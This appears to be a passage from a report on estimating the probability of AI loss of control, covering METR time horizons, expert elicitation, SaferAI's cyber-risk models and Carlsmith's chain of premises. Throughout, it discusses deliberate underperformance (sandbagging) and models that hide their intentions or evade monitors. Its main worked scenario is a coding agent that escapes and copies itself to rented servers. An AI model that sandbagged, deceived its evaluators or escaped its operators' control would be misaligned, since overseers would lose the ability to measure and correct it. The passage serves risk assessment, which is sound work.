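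Longer tests are the obvious replacement, but timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour, and there may be a stronger model by the time they finish. METR's request for new evaluation designs showed that models still score below the maximum on tests of judgement. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so progress in judgement may also be slower. An inability argument could therefore hold for a while for any route that can be shown to depend on long, open-ended planning.

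Otherwise the assessor has to set P(C) close to 1 and look for reassurance in evidence about attempts, safeguards and recovery.

### From 16 hours to 160

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's older suite can measure reliably. Suppose also that a route to loss of control needs work that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. To estimate the model's chance of completing that work, an evaluator has to extend the curve of success rate against task length to ten times the horizon.

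One assumption is that an agent's chance of success halves with every further 16 hours of task length. Over 160 hours, ten halvings reduce it to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that the agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every hour.

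Another assumption is that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall in proportion to task length. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 1 to 10 at 160 hours, which is a chance of one in eleven, or about 9%. METR's own curve has this form, with an extra parameter β for its steepness:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. Setting β to 1 gives the 9%. A smaller β means that success falls off more slowly.

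We can compare the two assumptions using existing data. Under the half-life model, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth, roughly 70 minutes against 12 hours. Part of that gap is an artefact of occasional failures on very short tasks, which flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the ratio rose to about a quarter.

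Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. The fits for leading models gave shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9. A value of 1 would mean a constant rate, and values below 1 mean that the rate declines. The table applies these fits, and two of METR's, to the example.

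| Assumption about how success falls with length | Chance of completing the 160-hour task |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (half-life) | 0.1% |
| Declining failure rate, shape 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Declining failure rate, shape 0.6 | 6% |
| Odds fall in proportion to length | 9% |
| METR's curve, one steepness for all models | 13% |
| METR's curve, steepness fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% |

METR checked how well each type of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve with one steepness for all models did best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the others. The evidence therefore favours 9% over 0.1%, though a careful assessor would use a range of about 0.5% to 20%.

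The true figure may be in the lower part of that range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that band. A curve fitted across this flat stretch will be too shallow for long tasks, so it will overestimate success at 160 hours. No measured task is close to that long, so every row of the table is an extrapolation.

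A 9% chance of success could mean that the model has a 9% chance on any such job, or that it reliably does 9% of such jobs and always fails the rest. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance, 20 copies attempting the same job have an 85% chance of at least one success. If the job is one the model can never do, 20 copies are no better than one. The truth seems to be a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs can separate the two explanations, but a horizon curve cannot, because it pools tasks that differ from each other.

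The probability of success also depends on whether the agent can retry failed stages. If the 160 hours consist of ten 16-hour stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the agent has a 0.1% chance of passing all ten on the first try, the same as the half-life estimate. If it can make up to five tries at each stage, its chance is (1 − 0.5^5)^10, or about 73%. Whether it gets those extra tries depends on whether the safeguards raise an alarm after a failed one. P(C) and P(F | C, A) are therefore hard to estimate separately for a long route.

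### Which way the errors push

A horizon estimated from too few tasks can be too high or too low. With the 9% curve, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) implies a 3% to 29% chance of success on the 160-hour task. With the half-life curve, the chance ranges from less than one in a billion to 19%, so an assessor who uses that curve is also far more exposed to error in the horizon.

A few tasks can greatly change a time-horizon estimate. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Horizons at high reliability are even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

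Errors in the human completion times can make METR's time horizons too long or too short. The times for the longest tasks are probably somewhat overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and METR's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of how long any one horizon is.

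Failing to draw out a model's full ability lowers the estimate. A poor scaffold or too little compute makes a model look weaker than it would be for someone who had spent months working with it. METR tunes its scaffold on the practice tasks and checks whether the model had enough compute to finish, but a full evaluation takes it only a week or two. Users keep finding better ways to run a model long after that, so a score from release week is a lower bound on what the model can do.

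Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also lowers the estimate, and adding more tasks doesn't correct it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks for it on GPT-5. Another AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR judge sandbagging unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist about whether anything could make the measurements misleading. The review depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answers, and the checklist depends on the developer answering honestly. Sandbagging is a bigger problem for inability arguments than for any other use of a score, because they rely entirely on a low score.

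For ordinary work, the gap between test and real setting pushes the estimate up, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while real jobs are messier. In March 2026 METR found that many code changes that passed SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, would not have been accepted into the projects they were meant for. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success with the companies' own data on real work. The extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the OpenAI ratio also held at 50% success, the 16-hour horizon would shrink to about half an hour, and the 9% would become 0.3%.

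That correction is too large to apply as it stands. One side of Naam's comparison is extrapolated from a general index of capability, and the other depends on which jobs the staff chose to hand over. The standard of success also differs, because maintainers reject code that is untidy or hard to maintain, while an escape only has to work once. On the other hand, nobody in METR's tasks is trying to stop the model, as somebody would be in a company with working safeguards.

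## Getting probabilities from experts

An assessor can use a curve fitted to test results to estimate whether a model could finish a 160-hour job. No such curve exists for whether a company could get rid of a copy of its coding agent that has escaped. The fault tree for the escaped agent put the chance of failing to remove it within thirty days at 20%, which was an invented number. To replace it, an assessor has to ask people who have cleaned up after break-ins, and record their answers in a form that others can check. Expert elicitation is the formal version of this. (People who test AI models also use "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability, which is a different job.)

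Jackson and colleagues think AI assessors rely on experts partly because existing tests don't capture real-world risk. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from. Expert judgement is therefore most useful for adjusting a measured result to conditions the test didn't cover. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted escape attempts. A security specialist can estimate how much worse it would do against an agent that hides its work, and explain why. A specialist asked for the chance that "safeguards fail" without any test result would have no figure to adjust.

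### Whom to ask, and what

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought a meaningful estimate requires knowledge of both AI and the field in question, but few people have both. Skilled forecasters can replace specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether they can on technical ones. In the escaped-agent scenario, the company's own security staff know the safeguards best. Because they also built those safeguards, an assessor would want outsiders on the panel too, and would have to give the outsiders enough detail to form an opinion.

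Experts need a specific scenario so that they all estimate the same thing. If asked "How likely is the company to fail to recover control?", one expert may imagine a single copy of the AI on a rented server whose owner responds when the company calls, while another imagines a copy that has earned money and rented more servers. A better question is: "An agent has started one copy of itself on a rented server abroad, and the company's monitor raised an alert an hour later. What is the probability that any copy is still running after thirty days?" This still doesn't specify whether the copy can pay for more servers, and a good panel will ask. Some panels estimate a whole outcome instead of a single step, as 46 biology and biosecurity experts did for epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

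If an expert gives only one number, the assessor can't tell how sure the expert is. People who have to give a 90% interval usually make it too narrow. In the IDEA protocol, a method for running expert panels, each expert therefore gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The assessor then rescales all the intervals to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40% and 60% confidence. To get a 90% interval, the assessor multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives a range of 5% to 50%.

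### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and separately send in estimates with their reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the arguments for unusually high or low values. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to the most senior person.

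*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues, 2026) describes a large three-round study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks.

Experts' estimates can converge because the experts learned something from each other, or because people dislike being the odd one out. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) modifies Delphi by dropping the aim of consensus. Experts make a first estimate alone, discuss it with the others to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and then make a second estimate alone. The assessor combines the second estimates mathematically, even if they are far apart.

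Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he described in a 1991 book, gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*. These are questions from the same field whose answers the assessor knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

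Over 20 seed questions, about two true answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least eight only about once in 2,400 such sets. Cooke's accuracy score also counts how often the truth falls above and below the expert's middle value. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by making every range enormous. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff.

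Performance weights do not always change the result much. In 2019, 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz compared the performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming with the equal-weighted one and found them close.

### Why seed questions are scarce

Specialists on ice sheets can write seed questions from decades of measurements. Loss of control has no past cases to draw on, so an assessor would have to use related questions, such as how long a task the next model will complete, how often a model breaks a rule in an unpublished staged test, or how long a company took to close an old security breach. These questions have answers, but they may measure the wrong skill. For example, someone who predicts test scores well may be bad at judging whether a security team would notice a forged log.

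For cyberattacks, SaferAI gives experts an estimate of how often criminals succeed without AI and asks them how much a model would change that rate. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline.

They also asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities for an attack, after falsifying three of the figures and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This check would be hard to repeat for loss of control, because the reviewer would have little basis for saying which probabilities were false.

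### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried to turn a test score into a probability in a pilot study. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a crime group attack a large company. The experts estimated only the fourth of the scenario's six components, the chance that the group creates and deploys malware after getting in through a phishing email. They started from a 25% baseline without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

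The researchers measured ability with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Each task has a first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five tasks relevant to malware and, for each one, told the experts to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve.

The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, nine attended, and two of those nine left after the first hour. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. This left seven final estimates for each of the first two tasks and five for each of the other three.

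The two-hour workshop took place online. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read about it and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The averages below come from their published final estimates.

| Cybench task | What it involves | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Finding hidden data in a malicious script | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
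| Network Tools | Exploiting a memory flaw in a program | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | Getting round a filter on Python commands | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Escaping a restricted Python environment | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | Getting past a web firewall | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarised the results as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. But none of the five final estimates for the hardest task was between 40% and 65%. Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of Group B each gave 38%.

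The two groups had reached opposite views of what the tasks show. Group A argued that many crime groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B argued that competition tasks are isolated, whereas real malware involves many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model effectively. After the discussion, one member of Group B wrote that they should think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network.

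The gap between the groups' averages grew from about one point on the easiest task to 34 points on the hardest. Each group's members heard the same arguments, so the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five. If the researchers had run only one group, the result would have been either 72% or 38%, and it would have looked much more certain.

The study had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Participants also asked how well the target was defended and how long the criminals had. It was unclear whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or solving it reliably. SaferAI's later method defines it as solving the task more than nine times out of ten.

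Models have since reached the top of the Cybench scale. AI World gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, a score of about 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% with thirty tries at each task, and Claude Mythos Preview then scored 100% on the first attempt. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same trend across other hacking tests.

The pilot therefore gives the same estimate for Mythos Preview as for any stronger model, 58% overall and 38% or 72% depending on the group. Further testing on Cybench can't narrow the gap between the groups, because the experts disagreed about what a perfect score means. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real harm, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

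### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

SaferAI used a longer procedure for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario was a ransomware gang attacking a small or medium-sized company. There were ten factors to estimate, including the number of gangs, the number of attacks per gang, the chance of success at several steps and the cost to the victim.

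For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI ability, which the researchers represented with tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Each expert therefore made fifty estimates, with four numbers and a written reason for each. They completed the first round in their own time, discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and then made all fifty estimates again in their own time.

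The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were confident even when they were far from the group. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability on one factor. These answers may have been carefully considered, or the experts may have lost track of the question.

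Experts also said that the test task often had little to do with the step they were estimating. For example, many found it hard to infer anything from a hacking task about the step in which the gang persuades the victim to pay. Some thought a model that was good at hacking would probably negotiate well too. Others replied that this was more likely when models gained most of their abilities from general training on text than it is now that companies also train them heavily on technical skills. Estimates for this step therefore depended on the experts' views on how companies train models, which hacking scores can't test.

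Even for more technical steps, a harder task was not always more relevant. When estimating the chance of breaking into a company's network, some experts thought a task about web-server software would help an attacker more than a harder task. For the number of gangs, one objection was that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for instance, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

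For loss of control, the equivalent would be to tell experts that a model has a 16-hour time horizon and ask how likely it is to get past a company's monitor. Their estimates would depend almost entirely on their theory of how time horizon relates to evading the monitor. Results from planted escape attempts against the same monitor would be much more direct evidence.

### Averaging 1%, 5% and 40%

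Suppose three experts answer the question about the escaped agent, and their estimates of the chance that a copy is still running after thirty days are 1%, 5% and 40%. The arithmetic mean is

(1% + 5% + 40%) / 3 ≈ 15.3%

and the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is

(0.01 × 0.05 × 0.40)^(1/3) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

If the company's limit is 10%, the choice of average determines whether it meets the limit.

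The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the three experts is right and the assessor can't tell which, because each estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being right. The mean is also never less than a third of the highest estimate, so two low estimates can't cancel out a high one. But one careless high estimate can dominate the result. If the third expert said 80%, the mean would rise to about 29%.

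The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by large factors, as estimates for rare events often do. It depends on the ratios between estimates, so going from 1% to 5% counts as a fivefold increase and going from 5% to 40% as an eightfold one. If the experts are all estimating the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative (for example, one is five times too low and another eight times too high), the errors tend to cancel.

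But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the first expert said 0.001% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall from 5.8% to about 0.6%, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 15.3% to 15.0%. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

The geometric mean can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The three experts' chances that every copy is gone are 99%, 95% and 60%, which have a geometric mean of about 83%. The geometric mean of their chances that at least one copy remains is 5.8%, so the total is only about 88%, although one of the two outcomes has to happen. Taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability fixes this, and gives a 6.6% chance that at least one copy remains.

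For the hardest task in the Cybench pilot, the arithmetic mean is 58% and the geometric mean is 56%, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters most when probabilities are small and differ by large factors, which is common in estimates of loss of control.

SaferAI's simulations pick one expert at random, with equal probability, for each draw, which has the same effect as an arithmetic mean. This is the safer default when the assessor doesn't know why the experts disagree, because it keeps the high estimate in the result. But the assessor should first try to find out why they disagree. If the 40% expert assumed that the copy could pay for more servers and the others assumed that it couldn't, they answered different questions, and clarifying the question would help more than either average.

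### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI and others have tried replacing human panels with language models, partly because human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and put them through the rounds of a Delphi study, with another copy as facilitator.

They first tested these panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict one AI agent's hidden score on a hacking benchmark from the other agents' scores. Panels of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' accuracy came from recognising the agents' names. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' predictions were little better than noise.

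Lorenz and Fritz also gave the panels the questions from the Cybench pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The panel must therefore have been far from Group B, and nobody knows which group was right. SaferAI found that its own simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative people. When human experts disagree, a simulated panel can match one group but not the other, so its agreement with one group is weak evidence of accuracy.

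SaferAI also compared simulated experts with the nine human ones. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the researchers combined all the factors, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the one based on the simulated estimates.

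Simulated panels also understate uncertainty. In the tests with known answers, the ranges that panel members gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the nine-expert study, different roles played by the same model gave first-round estimates only 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. Different models playing the same role gave estimates 4.8 points apart, and discussion reduced that gap only to 4.4. Five roles played by one model therefore provide little more than one opinion, and an assessor who wants a second opinion should use another company's model.

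Simulated panels are useful for finding badly worded questions because they cost little to rerun. In the rerun of the nine-expert study, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five members of each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the panels' reasoning. After they reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of ability.

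None of these tests asked a model about the behaviour of systems like itself. Doing so creates a problem that Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity, because the systems making the estimates have the same kind of design as the systems under assessment. They worry that more capable models, which may know more about how people evaluate them, could bias their answers. The problem is greatest for P(A | C), the chance that a capable system attempts something harmful. A model trained to describe AI systems as safe may underestimate this probability without intending to deceive.

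If an assessor asks a model how likely systems like it are to escape, a low answer is weak evidence, because a trustworthy model and one hiding its intentions could both give it. The assessor could reduce this problem by asking simulated experts only about other steps that could lead to loss of control, such as how quickly hosting companies respond to a complaint. The assessor could also have a panel predict how often models break rules in staged tests before the results are published, then compare the predictions with the results. Accurate predictions would show that the panel can predict behaviour in tests, but behaviour in real use may differ.

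## Combining the estimates into one probability

Once tests and expert panels have supplied an estimate for each step, usually with a range, the assessor has to combine them. The result can change more than twentyfold depending on whether the steps tend to happen together, so simply multiplying the estimates can give the wrong answer. SaferAI developed the most fully worked-out procedure, for cybercrime.

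### SaferAI's six steps

1. **Scenarios.** The researchers choose a small set of cases to stand for the whole risk. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI cut these to nine by dropping unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where AI would help little.
2. **Parameters.** They describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. They then split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it.
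3. **Baseline.** They estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case histories and a specialist's review.
4. **Risk indicators.** They pick a test score to represent AI ability for each parameter. Of more than twenty hacking benchmarks they kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, and rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model do the marking.
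5. **Mapping.** Experts estimate how each parameter would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. **Aggregation.** A simulation combines the estimates.

The calculation at the end is a product:

expected annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose 20 gangs each make 50 attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new model raises all four numbers by 30%, the expected damage rises to about $57 million a year, or 2.9 times as much.

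Experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter, so the researchers fit a curve to each set of answers. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. If an expert's best guess is 20% and the 90% interval runs from 5% to 50%, the fitted curve has a mean of about 26%, because the range extends further above the guess than below it. For quantities they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

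mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An expert who thinks 20 gangs is most likely, but considers anything from 10 to 100 plausible, has a mean estimate of about 32. Multiplying only the best guesses therefore usually gives too low a total.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. Each draw takes all its parameter values from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert who expects one parameter to be high may expect others to be high too, and mixing experts within a draw would lose that pattern.

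The simulation shows how uncertain the experts are about average annual damage, but not how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues say the method probably underestimates the total where rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

### What the nine cyber models produced

Human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-playing five specialists, supplied them for the other eight. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with an AI that can complete every task in both benchmarks.

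With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. It rose again with the stronger AI. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones in these estimates.

The two exceptions were espionage by a powerful state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated damage fell. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead experienced attackers. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. In the example above, the baseline range of 10 to 100 gangs gives a mean of 32. If a simulated specialist keeps 20 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 15 to 25, the mean falls to 20, a drop of over a third.

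The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They assumed that attackers could use the models without restrictions and that defenders would not improve their defences. Removing either assumption would probably lower the estimates.

### Moving the method to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe the method also applies to loss of control because loss of control also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. The escaped coding agent is a good test of this claim.

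The number of attackers becomes the number of runs, which is easier to count because a company can use its logs, while nobody knows exactly how many ransomware gangs exist. The number of attacks then depends on how often a run includes an escape attempt. Crime records help estimate how often gangs attack, but no such records exist for agents' escape attempts.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem. Without AI, the risk of a coding agent escaping is zero, so an expert cannot usefully say how many times larger it has become. SaferAI had the same problem with cybercrime. If unskilled hackers have never attacked the control systems of a uranium processing plant, the baseline numbers of attackers and attacks are both zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats choosing realistic values here as a different kind of problem from estimating how much an existing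 crime will grow. For loss of control, an assessor could use the previous model as the baseline and ask experts how much more likely the new one is to escape. An answer of "twice as likely" would help rank the two models, but the assessor would still need a probability for the older one.

There is also no record of past damage, and years without a loss of control would not show whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

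The division into steps, the use of ranges and the simulation carry over to loss of control. One of SaferAI's researchers has since said that the organisation is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk. An assessor who still wants a number has to multiply probabilities that have no baseline.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the risk from AI systems that seek power. He considered systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation, and he estimated the chance that they cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

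| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
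| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He does not seem to have published the changes to the premises behind the new figure, as Bates notes in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% would give about 10%. So would raising the third to 50%, the fourth to 80% and the fifth to 52%. These are different views of the future, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which one Carlsmith holds.

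### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the reader like a lot of confidence. A more general objection is that almost any event looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps, a problem critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

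A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump's nomination doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong, but 50% was a doubtful figure for the later stages, because a candidate who had survived the first four would have been much stronger than he had looked in August.

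Too much caution about individual steps can also make the combined estimate too low. If six steps each have a true probability of 98% and a cautious person puts each at 90%, the product is 53% instead of 89%. Multiplying the steps also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for these, and described the adjustment as unprincipled.

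Using more steps does not in itself bias the estimate, because if the conditional probabilities are right, the product is the same with three steps or thirty. Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how finely to divide a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but an expert who judges a whole outcome may allow for routes to it that the analyst never listed.

An assessor can check for bias by asking for both the probability of each step and the total probability. Bates did this in a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, using steps based on Carlsmith's. Unlike Carlsmith, Bates set no end date and asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) would be invented. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, only about a fifth lower than the average direct answer of 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents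 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the product was 29.6%, about a quarter lower than the average direct answer of 39.1%.

Multiplying the average estimates for each step can give a different result from averaging each person's total, even if the respondents made no errors. Suppose one person puts two steps at 90% each and another puts both at 10%. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The results differ because averaging each step separately ignores that the same person gave both high answers.

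### When the links move together

A hidden fact about the world can affect several links in the loss-of-control chain (capability, attempt, failed safeguards and failed recovery), so the links may not be independent. If they were independent and each had a probability of 30%, the chance of all four would be 0.30^4, or about 0.8%.

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the model is secretly much more able and more deceptive than its tests suggest, and that each link then has a probability of 90%. In the other 70% of cases each link has a probability of about 4%. The average for each link is still 30%, because 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 4.3% = 30%. But the chance of all four is now

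0.3 × 0.90^4 + 0.7 × 0.043^4 ≈ 0.197, or about 20%

which is 24 times the independent answer. Nearly all of it comes from the cases with the hidden factor.

The chain formula is still correct, because it uses conditional probabilities. Once an assessor learns that the model has the capability, the chance that the hidden factor is present rises from 30% to 90%, so the chance of an attempt, given the capability, is 81%. The remaining two links are each about 90%, and 0.30 × 0.81 × 0.90 × 0.90 is again about 20%. The 0.8% comes from using the average probability for each link instead of its probability given all the earlier links. An expert makes the same mistake when answering a question about safeguards without imagining a system that has already proved capable and hostile.

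If we know only that each of the four links has an average probability of 30%, the probability that all four occur could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It is 30% if the links always occur together and 0% if all four never occur together. Dependence between links can also lower the risk, for example if a company puts its strictest safeguards around its most capable models.

Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts avoid the problem because a risk model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Touzet and colleagues likewise criticise published attempts to quantify AI risk for neglecting dependence.

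SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between estimates. Experts estimate the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, assuming that the previous stage succeeded and that the AI has a stated level of ability. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. One possible remedy is a copula, a mathematical function that joins several distributions without changing any of them individually. To use one, experts would also have to estimate how strongly the distributions are linked.

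Murray and colleagues give an example of a hidden factor that would matter for loss of control. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its scores is too low. They expect that if a set of risk models included this possibility, its probability would matter more than any other parameter.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's essay uses a chain to argue that the risk is lower than most people concerned about AI believe. Its headline estimate is 1.6%. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if AI of this kind is invented.

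The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no sign of aliens. Bates generated many synthetic forecasts instead of multiplying the survey's average answers. For each forecast, Bates drew an answer for every step at random from the survey's range of answers and multiplied them.

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product of the three probabilities is high only if all three are high. It is 73% in one of the eight combinations, 8% in three, 0.9% in three, and 0.1% in one. The arithmetic mean is 12.5%, but half of the combinations give less than 1%.

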